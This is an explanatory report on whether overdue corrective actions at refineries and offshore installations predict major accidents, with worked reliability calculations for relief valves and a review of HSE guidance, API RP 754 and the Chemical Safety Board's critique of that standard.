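# Do overdue corrective actions predict major industrial accidents?

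## What an overdue corrective action is, and what predicting an accident would mean

Refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and offshore platforms hold large amounts of material that can burn, explode or poison people. The companies that run them look for weaknesses through inspections, audits, investigations of past incidents and hazard studies, which are structured reviews of what could go wrong in a process. When they find a problem, they assign someone at the site to fix it by a set date. This assigned fix is called a corrective action, and it is overdue if it is still open after that date.

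Many companies count their overdue actions and report the number to senior managers, and some regulators collect similar figures. Interest in such measures grew after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Companies and regulators hope that a long or growing list gives warning of a major accident, meaning a fire, explosion or release that kills several people or could easily have done so. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what people count and what they mean by "predict".

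### The life of one corrective action

Suppose an inspector at a refinery uses an ultrasonic gauge to measure the wall of a pipe that carries hot hydrocarbons. The wall was 7 millimetres thick when the pipe was installed ten years ago, and it is now 4. The site's minimum for safe operation is 3.4. If corrosion continues at the same rate, the wall will reach that minimum in about two years. An engineer decides to replace the section, names a maintenance supervisor as the owner of the action, and sets a due date 100 days away, during a planned shutdown of the unit.

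The shutdown crew runs out of time to replace the old pipe, so the corrective action becomes overdue on day 101. The pipe wall is less than a tenth of a millimetre thinner than at the inspection, so the danger is hardly greater than it was the day before. The due date was an engineer's judgement about how long the site could reasonably wait.

On day 300 the site manager signs a deferral, an approved postponement of the due date, and moves the job to the next shutdown. The action drops off the overdue list, although the same thin pipe is still in service. A careful site takes precautions in the meantime, such as running the line at lower pressure or measuring the pipe wall every month. Eventually welders put in the new section and the supervisor closes the action. Someone else should then check that the weld is sound and the new pipe is the right alloy.

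Washington State has put much of this sequence into law. The Washington Administrative Code's *Corrective action program*, in force since 27 December 2024, covers fixes from hazard analyses, incident investigations and compliance audits. The employer must give each one a completion date and a responsible person. Fixes from audits and incident investigations must be finished within 18 months, and most others within 30. Work that needs a process shutdown must be done at the first regularly scheduled one. An employer who cannot meet the limit must write down why, set a new timeline and keep sufficient interim safeguards in place to protect employees. The employer may also reject a recommendation in writing, though not on grounds of cost alone, and a rejected recommendation never becomes a corrective action that could be overdue.

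Practice is often looser than this. In 2017 regulators from six European countries audited ageing offshore platforms. *Maintaining Safe Operations*, by Knudsen, El Halimi and colleagues, reported problems with the quality of deferrals and found that most operators relied on informal checks of completed maintenance rather than systematic ones. Without a systematic check, "closed" means only that somebody declared the work finished. Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, writes that managers under pressure to close audit actions can improve the figure by doing each one less thoroughly, and can do so in good conscience.

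### Repairs, routine checks and backlogs

Preventive maintenance is the scheduled inspection, testing and servicing that a site does before anybody knows of a fault. Corrective maintenance is the repair of a known fault. It only partly overlaps with corrective actions. Rewriting a misleading emergency procedure is a corrective action but involves no repair, and a worn pump seal may go straight to the workshop without any audit or hazard study. Terms also vary. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses "safety action item" for things such as the follow-up to a hazard analysis or an incident investigation, while maintenance departments speak of work orders or repair orders.

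Late preventive work is dangerous in a different way from late repairs, because the site does not know what the work would have found. Energy Voice, a trade news outlet, reported a case similar to the invented one. On the Ninian South platform in the North Sea, British inspectors found pipe sections with little or no flow that had last been inspected more than five years earlier. Some appeared overdue for another inspection while nearing the minimum wall thickness for safe operation.

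A site's backlog is all the safety work it has identified but not yet done. Some of that work may not be due yet, so the backlog can grow while the amount of overdue work stays the same. Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, counts the two separately. On the Norwegian shelf, the hours of corrective maintenance that companies had identified but not performed rose by about 8.5 per cent during 2024, while the hours past their deadline stayed at roughly the level of recent years.

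### Four ways to count

The usual measures are the number of overdue actions, the percentage overdue, the average age and the hours of undone work. The percentage can be calculated with different denominators. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-backed body in the United States, divides the past-due actions by those "currently due", meaning those due today or earlier. For hazard studies, it also offers a version that divides by all open actions. The first formula makes sense only if the denominator includes completed actions, because otherwise nearly every action in it would be past due and every site would score close to 100 per cent.

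Take the refinery again, and say the thinning pipe was one of ten corrective actions that the site assigned on the same day. By day 300 the site has finished six small ones, such as replacing worn labels, at ten hours each. Their due dates have all passed. Four actions remain open:

- the pipe replacement, which needs 300 hours and is 200 days late;
- a revised emergency procedure, which needs 20 hours and is 20 days late;
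- a new gas detector, which needs 50 hours and is not yet due;
- a repair to a relief valve (a device that opens to let off excess pressure), which needs 30 hours and is not yet due.

The table gives the result just before and just after the manager signs the deferral for the pipe.

| Measure | Before the deferral | After the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Number overdue | 2 | 1 |
| Overdue as a share of actions due so far | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
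| Overdue as a share of open actions | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Average lateness of overdue actions | 110 days | 20 days |
| Average age of open actions since assignment | 300 days | 300 days |
| Hours of undone work | 400 | 400 |

The count of two overdue actions understates how much work is left. The crew did the easy jobs first, so 400 of the original 460 hours, or 87 per cent, are still to be done. The deferral improves every figure that depends on due dates but doesn't change the age of the actions or the hours of work remaining. Average lateness can also mislead. If the site had finished the emergency procedure and left the pipe alone, the plant would have been slightly safer, but the average would have risen from 110 days to 200.

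None of these measures takes account of how dangerous each item is. The relief valve needs a tenth of the pipe's hours and might matter more. Sites and regulators partly address this by marking some equipment as safety-critical and counting it separately. According to Energy Voice, British inspectors found 424 overdue repair orders at the operator Perenco in 2022, of which 237 were for safety or safety-critical items. Others count in hours. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea* gives a safety-critical backlog of 17,800 hours for the Magnus platform in December 2022. About 10,000 of those hours were deferred work on explosion-protected electrical equipment, which a count of overdue items can miss. Nobody can use these two figures to rank the operators, because the Perenco orders cover various UK assets, the Magnus hours cover a single platform,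 and converting orders into hours would require the underlying lists.

### What kind of measure an overdue count is

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Personal safety deals with everyday hazards, such as falls, crushed hands and vehicle accidents. Hopkins stresses that these everyday hazards cause most injuries and deaths at hazardous plants, so a low injury rate is a very poor guide to the chance of an explosion. He remarks that nobody would judge an airline's flight safety by how often its staff get hurt at work.

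Maintenance can even push injury counts and major accident risk in opposite directions. Knudsen and colleagues point out that doing the work exposes the crew to ordinary injuries, while doing it badly, late or not at all may lead to a major accident, often through a fault that has been hidden for years. If a site sent in extra crews to clear its overdue repairs, its injury count might go up while its explosion risk went down.

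Barriers are equipment or procedures that stop a hazard from causing an accident, or that limit the harm. In the refinery example, the pipe wall keeps the hydrocarbons in. If it fails, the gas detector should raise the alarm and the emergency procedure should get people away. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes weaknesses in barriers as holes. It says a major accident happens when several barriers have holes at the same time, though one serious failing in a critical barrier may be enough. Three of the four open actions in the table's example concern barriers against the same leak, but a count of actions doesn't show that connection.

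HSE and CCPS both divide safety measures into leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator describes the state of the safeguards before an accident and is meant to warn of one. A lagging indicator counts harmful events or failures that have already happened. The American Petroleum Institute's standard RP 754 arranges such measures in four tiers, from serious releases at the top to the working of management systems at the bottom. A count of overdue corrective actions is normally a leading indicator.

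The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not firm. Hopkins noticed that an alarm failing a routine test is a leading indicator under HSE's formal definition but a lagging one in an example from the same guide. He finds it more useful to ask whether an indicator counts safety work done on time, faults found by that work, or failures in normal operation. For pipes, these would be the share of wall measurements done on schedule, the share of measurements below the minimum, and the number of leaks.

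Overdue counts measure whether people did safety work on time. Hopkins objects to relying on such measures because a site can fall behind on its tests while all its equipment works, or test on time and find that much of its equipment fails. The first half of this objection is weaker for overdue corrective actions than for overdue tests, because a corrective action starts from a problem that somebody has already found, though that problem may or may not be serious.

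### Three claims that "predict" can make

Safety indicators cannot predict accidents with certainty, and the bodies that publish them don't claim they can. When Havtil released its figures for 2025, it warned that its indicators offer "no guarantee for the future". An indicator might show that an accident is more or less likely. The claim that overdue actions predict accidents can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

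The claim that **sites with more overdue work have more accidents** is about differences between sites, which is all a regulator needs to know when deciding where to send inspectors first. Testing it requires overdue counts from many sites, using the same definition and covering a period before the accidents. The timing matters because accident investigations lead to new corrective actions, some of which will be overdue. A researcher who used counts from after the accidents would mistake an effect of the accidents for a cause.

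The base rate is how often accidents happen across all sites, for instance one major accident per thousand sites per year. The risk ratio is the accident rate at sites with long lists of overdue actions divided by the rate at sites without them. If sites with long lists had two accidents per thousand sites per year and the rest had one, the risk ratio would be 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the length of the list didn't help predict accidents. The comparison also has to be between similar sites. A big old refinery has more pipes than a small new one, so it has more late repairs and more places to leak. Comparing the two would produce a risk ratio above 1 even if late repairs did no harm.

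**A rise in overdue actions at one site warns of an accident there soon.** HSE makes a similar claim about process safety indicators in general, saying they can give early warning that critical controls have deteriorated. A site manager can use a rise to decide whether to shut down a unit only if the claim holds for overdue actions. Comparing sites cannot establish this, because a refinery whose list is always long could have a high accident rate year after year without any rise beforehand. The evidence has to follow sites over time and show how often a rise was followed by an accident within a stated period, how often it was not, and how many accidents happened without a prior rise.

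Researchers would have to pool the histories of many sites because, as Hopkins says, catastrophic accidents are too infrequent at any single site to give a meaningful rate. They would also need to know why each site's list of corrective actions grew, since a thorough new audit can add fifty actions in a week without making the site more dangerous.

**Clearing the overdue work would prevent accidents.** This is a causal claim. Hopkins makes it when he lists lateness in corrective actions among several useful indicators and writes that better performance on them "must enhance process safety". He argues from how safety controls work and doesn't compare accident rates. Good evidence would come from sites that cleared their overdue work for reasons unrelated to the condition of the site. For example, a regulator might order half of a group of similar sites to catch up and leave the other half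 alone for the time being, so that researchers could compare accidents in the two halves. Investigating a single accident can establish that doing a particular repair on time would have prevented that explosion, but not how many other explosions timely repairs would prevent.

The comparison between sites could hold up even if this causal claim is false. A company that is short of money may repair its pipes late and also train its operators badly. If the bad training causes the accidents, clearing every overdue repair will not prevent them. Conversely, replacing the thin pipe may well avert a rupture at that refinery even if most overdue items across the industry are worn labels and the length of overdue lists therefore has no relation to accidents.

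## Why unfinished safety work could raise the chance of an accident

Overdue safety work can be associated with accidents for three reasons. The simplest is that the overdue repair would have prevented the accident. In the refinery example, the thin pipe bursts because nobody replaced it, and installing a new section would have removed the danger.

A single cause can also delay safety work and weaken other barriers. Suppose the refinery has too few maintenance technicians. They fall behind on the pipe replacement, rush the calibration of gas detectors, and skip the second check of the valves before a crew opens a line. An accident could then start with a valve that never appeared on any list of corrective actions. If the manager clears the list by moving technicians off calibration, the overdue count falls, but the risk may rise.

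Delays may also reflect managers' priorities. A manager who puts off a shutdown three times to meet a production target probably makes similar choices elsewhere, such as when deciding whether operators may stop a unit because a reading looks odd. Okoh and Haugen write in *Improving the Robustness and Resilience Properties of Maintenance* that companies in the process industries may put production ahead of safety. This general observation doesn't establish that late repairs are a good sign of such priorities.

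Sites with long lists of overdue actions would have more accidents whether the missing fixes cause the accidents or a staff shortage causes both the accidents and the delays. Clearing the list should remove the risk only where the missing fix would have prevented the accident. Investigators can check whether the equipment that failed had an overdue action against it. It should have one if missing fixes cause the accidents, whereas a staff shortage could cause an accident anywhere on the site.

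### A late test on one device

Engineers can calculate the effect of delay on safety devices that sit idle most of the time. A relief valve may stay shut for years. If corrosion jams it, the fault stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the pressure rises and it fails to open. λ (lambda) is the rate at which such hidden failures occur, and τ (tau) is the time between tests. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of teaching notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), derives the effect of delay from these two quantities.

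Each test either confirms that the valve works or leads to a repair, so the chance that the valve is jammed just afterwards is zero. If the valve jams at a constant rate λ, the chance that it is jammed at time t after the test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line from zero to λτ, where τ is the time between tests. Dangerous pressure could arise at any point in that time, so the chance that the valve is jammed when it is needed is the average over the interval, about λτ/2. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand.

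Say λ is 0.02 a year, or one hidden failure per valve every 50 years. With a test every year, the average is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, so the valve would fail to open on one in a hundred of the occasions when the plant needed it. If the site does the test a year late, the chance goes on climbing to 0.04, and the average over the two years is 0.02. The overdue year taken alone is worse, at 0.03, because the valve enters it with a 0.02 chance of having failed already. (Without the straight-line shortcut, the one-year and two-year averages are 0.0099 and 0.0197, so the shortcut does little harm here.)

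These numbers are close to those for real valves. In *A Risk Aspect of Periodic Testing on Pressure Relief Valves*, Lee, Barros and colleagues (2022) used a failure rate of about 0.018 a year, derived from an offshore reliability handbook. They calculated an average failure chance of 0.011 with yearly tests, 0.022 with tests every two years and 0.043 with tests every four. The simple formula gives 0.009 for yearly tests. Their figure is a little higher mainly because they assumed the crew has a one in ten chance of missing a jammed valve.

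Most overdue tests would find a working valve. If valves jam at a rate of 0.02 a year, about 98 of every 100 yearly tests find nothing wrong. A site that has 50 such valves and falls a year behind on testing all of them should expect about two jammed valves by the end of the second year, compared with the one that would be normal just before the yearly tests. The backlog of 50 tests therefore means about one extra jammed valve, and nobody at the site knows which valve it is.

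### Two devices and the causes they share

Plants often install two safety devices where one would do, so that protection remains if one fails. If the devices fail independently and the crew tests both on the same day, the chance that both have failed by time t after a test is about (λt)², where λ is the failure rate of each device. The average chance over a test interval of length τ is (λτ)²/3. With λ at 0.02 a year, this average is 0.00013 for yearly testing and 0.00053 for testing every two years. Doubling the interval quadruples the average because each device is twice as likely to be broken when it is needed.

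The yearly figure is higher than 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, because both devices are least reliable at the same time, just before their shared test date. NTNU calculates that testing the second device halfway between tests of the first cuts the average by 38 per cent, with no extra tests.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* lists the assumptions behind formulas of this kind: the devices are identical, they fail independently and at a constant rate, hidden failures matter far more than those that alarms reveal at once, and each test leaves the device as good as new. The constant rate is doubtful for relief valves because corrosion is a main reason they jam. If the rate rises with time since the last overhaul, a late test is more dangerous than the formula suggests.

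*Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) gives visual inspection as an example of a test that finds some failures but leaves others hidden until a full test. Delaying a partial test like this matters less than delaying a full one, because even on time it would have caught only some of the faults.

The result depends most on the assumption that the valves fail independently. Two valves of the same make, in the same corrosive gas, may jam for the same reason. Engineers usually write β (beta) for the share of failures that have a common cause, and treat those failures as failures of a single device. The average probability that both valves have failed then becomes βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3.

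To find realistic values of β, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, went through about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They put the shared part at 11 per cent for relief valves and at up to 20 per cent for other equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. The installations varied a great deal, and some had no such failures in certain types of equipment. With 11 per cent, the results look like this:

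| Average chance of failing when needed (λ = 0.02 a year) | Test every year | Test every two years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 times |
| Two devices, independent failures | 0.00013 | 0.00053 | 4 times |
| Two devices, 11% of failures shared | 0.0012 | 0.0026 | 2.2 times |

The second device would make the protection 75 times as reliable if the two devices failed independently, but with shared causes the improvement is only about eightfold. With yearly tests, shared failures account for more than 90 per cent of the remaining risk. Lundteigen and Rausand get a similar result, 87 per cent, for a system that needs two of its three devices to work. Shared causes also weaken the effect of a late test, so testing a year late roughly doubles the danger for the pair, as it does for a single device.

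The shared causes include people as well as corrosion. Hauge and colleagues mention common procedures and maintenance staff, such as one operator who calibrates every level gauge on a vessel and could make the same mistake on all of them. Rahimi and Rausand (2013) study such influences in operating plants in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*. An overstretched crew could therefore raise β even with no tests overdue. If rushed work raised β from 11 to 20 per cent, the pair's chance of failure with yearly tests would rise from 0.0012 to 0.0021, most of the way to the 0.0026 that results from testing a year late.

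### When the site already knows about the fault

The formulas above apply to late tests, but an overdue fix for a known fault needs a different calculation. If a test finds that a relief valve is jammed and the plant keeps running for a month without repairing it, the valve's chance of failing when needed is 1 for that month. Averaged over a year, this is about 0.08, roughly eight times the risk from hidden failures in the same valve.

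Redundancy helps here only if the second device stays in service. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of two devices, each with a failure rate of about 0.009 a year, yearly tests and a one-month repair time. The average chance that hidden failures disable both devices is 0.000026. If the crew disconnects both devices to repair one while the plant keeps running, repairs add 0.00146 to the chance that the plant is unprotected, more than 50 times the contribution from hidden failures. If the operators shut the plant down during repairs, the repairs add nothing.

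The risk from a known fault depends on what the site does before the repair as well as on how late the repair is. For example, two sites might each report a repair as 30 days overdue when one has stopped the equipment and the other is running it unprotected. Hauge and colleagues found that installations normally corrected automatically detected faults within a few days, but several took weeks.

Many corrective actions don't fit either calculation, because the fault has weakened a barrier without disabling it. The thin pipe, for example, still holds its contents. To work out its chance of rupture, an engineer would need to estimate how fast the metal is corroding and how much the pressure varies, because no general formula converts "200 days late" into a probability.

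### One late test against 500 late documents

A failed relief valve does no harm until the pressure rises. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises once every ten years, and the vessel bursts if its valve doesn't open, because no other device protects it. If the valve is tested yearly and has a 0.01 chance of failing to open when needed, the chance of a burst is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand per year. If the valve's chance of failing is 0.03 in a year when its test is overdue, the chance of a burst that year is 0.1 × 0.03, or three in a thousand. The late test adds two in a thousand to the risk, but a year without a burst is still by far the most likely outcome.

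Suppose a second site has tested all its valves but has 500 overdue paperwork items, such as unsigned training records and drawings in an old format. If each item adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an accident, together they add one in 2,000. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but it is probably not too low for an unsigned form. The second site then has 500 times as many overdue items as the first but a quarter of the added risk.

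Sorting the list into important and unimportant items helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the danger of one late item depends on which others are late. Suppose two relief valves on the same vessel fail independently, and the chance that both fail is normally 0.00013. If one valve's test is overdue, that chance averages 0.00033 over the overdue year. If both tests are overdue, it averages 0.00093. The second late test adds three times as much risk as the first, though the valves are identical. Two late tests on separate vessels would not interact this way. HSE's guidance partly deals with this by tying each indicator to a particular barrier.

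Unfinished paperwork can also be dangerous. If a drawing shows a valve in the wrong place, a crew may open a pipe that still contains gas. An item's category is a poor guide to its importance, so someone who understands the process has to judge what could happen if it stays unfinished.

### Maintenance work causes leaks too

The calculations so far leave out the dangers of testing. To test a relief valve, a crew normally closes the valves around that section, drains or vents it, removes the relief valve, blocks the open ends and takes the valve to a workshop. Afterwards they reverse these steps and bring the equipment back up to pressure. A mistake during removal or reinstallation can release gas.

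*Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations* (Vinnem and Røed, 2015) covers all 78 reported leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms per second from process equipment on the Norwegian shelf in 2008–2014. About 60 per cent happened while people were doing manual work on systems that are normally under pressure. Almost a third happened in connection with preventive maintenance, the most common activity at the time of a leak. The most frequent contributing factor was that nobody had carried out a required check of the work.

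Relief valves are a good example because plants have so many of them. *Maintenance of petroleum process plant systems as a source of major accidents? (2016)* attributes about one leak a year on Norwegian offshore installations to their periodic recertification. Gas also escaped on the Heimdal platform while a crew was preparing to test two emergency shutdown valves, when gas at 129 bar reached a closed valve rated for 16 bar. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil) estimated the leak at 3,500 kilograms. Havtil's *Investigation of an incident with personal injury and gas leak* lists the isolation plan and the check that the system was free of pressure among the underlying causes of a 2023 gas leak and injury on the Statfjord B platform.

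The 60 per cent is the share of leaks that happened during manual work. It doesn't show that plants should do less maintenance, because it doesn't count the jobs crews completed without a leak or the leaks their work prevented. If somebody replaced a corroded pipe in time, the leak they prevented is not among the 78. Nearly all the leaks were also far from disasters, and the work that causes most small leaks may not be the work that causes explosions.

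The case for fewer tests is stronger when a particular test has a small benefit and a known danger. In the model by Lee and colleagues, testing relief valves every four years instead of every year meaningfully reduced leaks. The Norwegian industry's standard for these valves allows a failure probability of 0.04, and Lee and colleagues suggest that testing every two or three years may be best. By that reckoning, a valve on a yearly schedule could be a full year overdue and still meet the standard. However, they assumed the crew's error rates and didn't weigh the harm from a small leak against the harm from a burst vessel. *Optimization of recertification intervals for PSV based on major accident risk* (Okoh, Haugen and Vinnem, 2016) addresses the same question, aiming to minimise the risk to personnel.

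The danger of the work also affects how a site should clear a backlog. If it tries to catch up on a year of valve tests in a month, crews will open many lines in a short time, and they may be tired and rush their checks. Doing the work during a shutdown, when the equipment is already empty, avoids some of this danger but leaves some items overdue until then.

Broader figures on accidents linked to maintenance include work that people did badly as well as work they didn't do, and only the second could have been on an overdue list. Metcalfe, Røed and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Maintenance as a Cause to Incidents*, cite earlier research that linked maintenance to 44 per cent of 183 major accidents in Europe and the United States. In their own review, they judged it a factor in 18 of 23 Norwegian leaks from 2018–2021.

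The result also depends on who classifies the causes. Ten of 17 public investigations had named maintenance as a contributing factor, but Metcalfe and colleagues found it in all 17 because they included planning, goals and requirements. Five of the eight operating companies they asked said that inadequate maintenance contributes to dangerous situations only to a small extent. That answer deserves limited weight because, according to Havtil's *Maintenance as a cause of incidents*, the companies have few routines for investigating the connection.

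Leak counts alone are unlikely to show how much the safety work helps. Vinnem and Røed (2012) reported an average of 14 leaks a year for 2008–2011, and Havtil recorded five in 2025, so one leak more or less now changes the yearly total by a fifth. Dahl, Kilskar and colleagues (2017), in *Measures against hydrocarbon leaks*, searched the literature for ways to determine whether preventive measures had reduced leaks and found none. They explained that leaks are too rare to compare the numbers before and after a measure. The models they found estimate a measure's effect from assumptions about how leaks arise.

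### Plants that look harder have longer lists

A corrective action exists only if somebody has found a fault and written it down. Imagine two refineries that each have 200 faults. Refinery A inspects lightly, finds 80 of them and fixes 70 on time. Refinery B inspects thoroughly, finds 160 and fixes 100 on time.

| | Refinery A | Refinery B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults present at the start | 200 | 200 |
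| Faults found | 80 | 160 |
| Fixed on time | 70 | 100 |
| Overdue | 10 | 60 |
| Faults still present, known or not | 130 | 100 |

B has six times as many overdue actions as A, but fewer faults. It has also identified 60 of its remaining 100 faults, so it can lower the pressure or post a watch at those 60, while A has identified only 10 of its 130. The percentage of actions overdue also makes B look worse, at 38 per cent against 13 per cent for A.

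Real companies record faults unevenly. Metcalfe and colleagues found that the Norwegian operators were well aware of defects in equipment they had classed as barriers, but less aware of defects elsewhere. Most entered only incidents and near misses in their incident databases, although the regulator's term also covers dangerous conditions that haven't yet led to anything. These habits make it risky to compare one company's list with another's, although the study did not measure how much they change a list's length.

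The same effect can mislead a manager who watches a single site over time. If B halved its inspections next year, it would find fewer faults and its list of corrective actions would probably shrink. Late tests can also shorten the list, because a jammed valve can't become an overdue repair until somebody tests it. A site falling behind on preventive maintenance may therefore report an improving record on corrective actions. To tell whether the improvement is real, a manager would also need to know how many inspections and tests the site had completed, and how many faults they revealed.

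## What official guidance and industry standards ask plants to count

In its 2006 guide, HSE tells companies to choose indicators in pairs so that managers don't have to interpret any count on its own. The US refining industry's own standard, RP 754, includes prompt closure of safety actions among many suggested measures.

### Two kinds of indicator for each control

HSE wrote its guide, also known by its number HSG254, with Britain's Chemical Industries Association. The two bodies had been working on indicators since the investigation of a series of incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. Companies don't have to follow the guide, but those that do will normally satisfy the law, and inspectors may refer to it as an example of good practice. The method has six steps:

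1. Appoint someone to lead the work and involve senior managers.
2. Decide what could go wrong and where, such as a leak from a tank or an overfilled road tanker.
3. List the systems that control these risks, describe what success means for each, and choose a lagging indicator that shows whether the site is achieving it.
4. Identify the tasks that each system depends on, choose leading indicators for them, and set a tolerance for each indicator.
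5. Collect the figures and report them to senior managers.
6. Review performance regularly, and the choice of indicators every few years.

A risk control system is the part of a site's safety management that deals with one risk or activity, such as staff training or equipment inspection and maintenance. HSE uses the term "dual assurance" for giving every important system both a leading and a lagging indicator. Managers can use the leading indicator to see whether people are doing the work the system depends on, and the lagging indicator to see whether the system is failing anyway.

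The guide's worked example is a chemical storage site with two groups of 80 tanks holding petrol, methanol and other dangerous liquids. Ships unload at a jetty through flexible hoses, and drivers fill road tankers on site. For inspection and maintenance, the goal is no unexpected leaks from failed hoses, pumps, valves, pipes, tanks or instruments, and the lagging indicator is the number of such leaks.

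HSE considers four leading indicators for this system and keeps two. One is the percentage of safety-critical equipment that works to specification when inspected or tested. The other is the percentage of maintenance actions completed on time, which HSE includes because managers need "a complete picture of any backlog of faults" in safety-critical equipment.

Each leading indicator needs a tolerance, the level at which staff must tell senior managers that performance has slipped. Suppose the managers of the storage site set it at 95 per cent of maintenance actions completed on time. In one month 40 actions fall due and the crew completes 36 on time, or 90 per cent. The person who collects the figures alerts the managers, who find out why the other four are late. If one of the four is to replace a worn hose at the jetty, the managers might take the hose out of use until the crew replaces it.

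The 95 per cent figure is invented, because the worked example has no numerical tolerances. HSE lets a company insist on 100 per cent or accept some delay, as long as the management team, not the person responsible for the work, chooses the level. A tolerance is therefore the level at which managers want to step in, and nobody has calculated that leaks become likely below 95 per cent.

HSE rejected another common indicator, progress with the inspection schedule, because the percentage of equipment that passes inspection is closer to the result that matters. It reasoned that a site can't calculate that percentage without doing the inspections. But if staff inspect only half the hoses and all of those pass, the indicator is 100 per cent whatever the condition of the rest. To avoid this, a site would also have to report missed inspections.

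The pairs are also meant to help managers check whether they are measuring the right things. If the leading indicators look bad but the lagging indicator looks good, HSE concludes that the leading indicators are probably too remote from the control that matters. If the leading indicators look good but the leaks continue, the control is probably ineffective.

The advice about bad leading indicators is risky to apply at a single site. If late hose repairs doubled the expected number of leaks from one every two years to one every year, the site would still have a 37 per cent chance of no leaks in the next year. A manager who then decided that late repairs were the wrong thing to measure would be discarding a valid warning because of chance.

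Only two of the 15 leading indicators in the finished set for the storage site measure whether staff complete repairs on time. One covers general equipment, and the other covers instruments and alarms.

### The four tiers of RP 754

The explosion at Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that refiners lacked effective indicators of process safety. In 2007 it recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union write a standard together. The union left the drafting committee in 2009 to protest what it saw as an unbalanced membership, and API finished the standard.

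API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), usually called RP 754, has four tiers. The examples in the table come from a presentation of the standard by API (2024).

| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Who defines the measure | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More serious releases | Injury that keeps a worker off the job; fire damage above $100,000 | API | The public |
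| 2 | Less serious releases | Injury that US employers must record; fire damage above $2,500 | API | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure outside safe limits; pipe inspection with an unacceptable result | Each company | Employees, and the local community if the site chooses |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Closure of safety actions; training completed on schedule | Each company | Employees, and the local community if the site chooses |

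The thin pipe from the earlier example could count in any tier. Replacing it late would affect a Tier 4 measure. An inspection that found its wall thinner than the site's minimum would count in Tier 3. If the pipe burst, the release would count in Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on the harm and the amount released.

API compares sites of different sizes by counting events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the hours that 100 people work in a year. A refinery with 2,000 workers and two Tier 1 events in a year would have a rate of 0.1.

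No such comparison is possible for Tier 4. The standard requires companies to use Tier 4 indicators, but each company chooses and defines its own. API (2012) argued at a CSB hearing that sites need this flexibility because they range from simple blending plants to plants running processes at extreme temperatures and pressures, each with different barriers. API collects data on only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in its annual survey of US sites.

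Flexibility is easier to justify for some measures than for others. A blending plant may have no reactor temperature to report, but every site can calculate the percentage of its safety actions that are overdue. The CCPS metrics guide already has a formula for this that all companies could adopt.

To compare their counts of late repairs, companies would need to agree on how to set deadlines and treat deferrals, as well as on a common formula. One company might allow a year for a repair that another expects within a month, and it would then report fewer late repairs even if it worked no faster.

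### The Chemical Safety Board's verdict

In June 2012 the CSB's members voted two to one to rate API's response to the recommendation as acceptable but unfinished. The CSB's director of recommendations, Gomez (2012), explained the reasons in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* at the hearing where API defended the standard.

He credited API with establishing that companies should use process safety indicators and publish some of the results. He also approved of the event rates, which allow comparisons between sites, and of including contractors' incidents and working hours.

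His main criticism was that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events are too rare to show how most individual sites are doing. A statistician working for the CSB estimated that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and about 80 per cent of US refineries have fewer than 1,000 employees. At many sites the rate would have to at least double before anyone could reliably tell the change from chance. Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures are more frequent, but they have no common definitions, so a company can use them only to compare a site with its own past.

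Gomez thought the standard also left out some revealing events, such as small fires that crews contain with steam jets. He wanted stronger protection for employees who report near misses or insist on corrective actions. Such protection affects the accuracy of an overdue count, because a supervisor who fears punishment may avoid recording an action that the site has no money to complete. Managers held a large majority on the drafting committee, which had little or no input from statisticians or epidemiologists.

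To show that companies were using RP 754, API reported that 32 of them, with 92 per cent of US refining capacity, had submitted 2011 data to a refiners' association. API also took the attendance of 50 or more people at each of its quarterly webinars as a sign that the standard was useful for improving safety. Participation and attendance show that the industry took RP 754 seriously, but they do not show that releases had become rarer or that any indicator had given warning of one.

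API published a third edition in 2021. The changes included compulsory severity scores for serious events, more detailed recording of causes, and data collection from chemical plants outside the petroleum industry. The CSB closed the recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action" (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022), although the drafting committee still had no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. None of the improvements the CSB listed addressed Gomez's complaint about Tier 4, and according to API's presentation two years later, each company was still to define its own Tier 4 measures. API (2026) announced a fourth edition in August 2026.

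### Hopkins's order of preference

Under HSE's formal definitions, leading indicators measure failings that routine checks discover, and lagging indicators measure failings that incidents reveal. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins points out that measures of late work fit neither definition, although HSE's examples list them as leading indicators.

He proposes instead that a company count the events closest to a disaster that still happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If hoses at the storage site leak ten times a year, managers should track leaks. If they leak once in ten years, managers should track more frequent events, such as hoses failing inspection, and then whether people do inspections and repairs on time.

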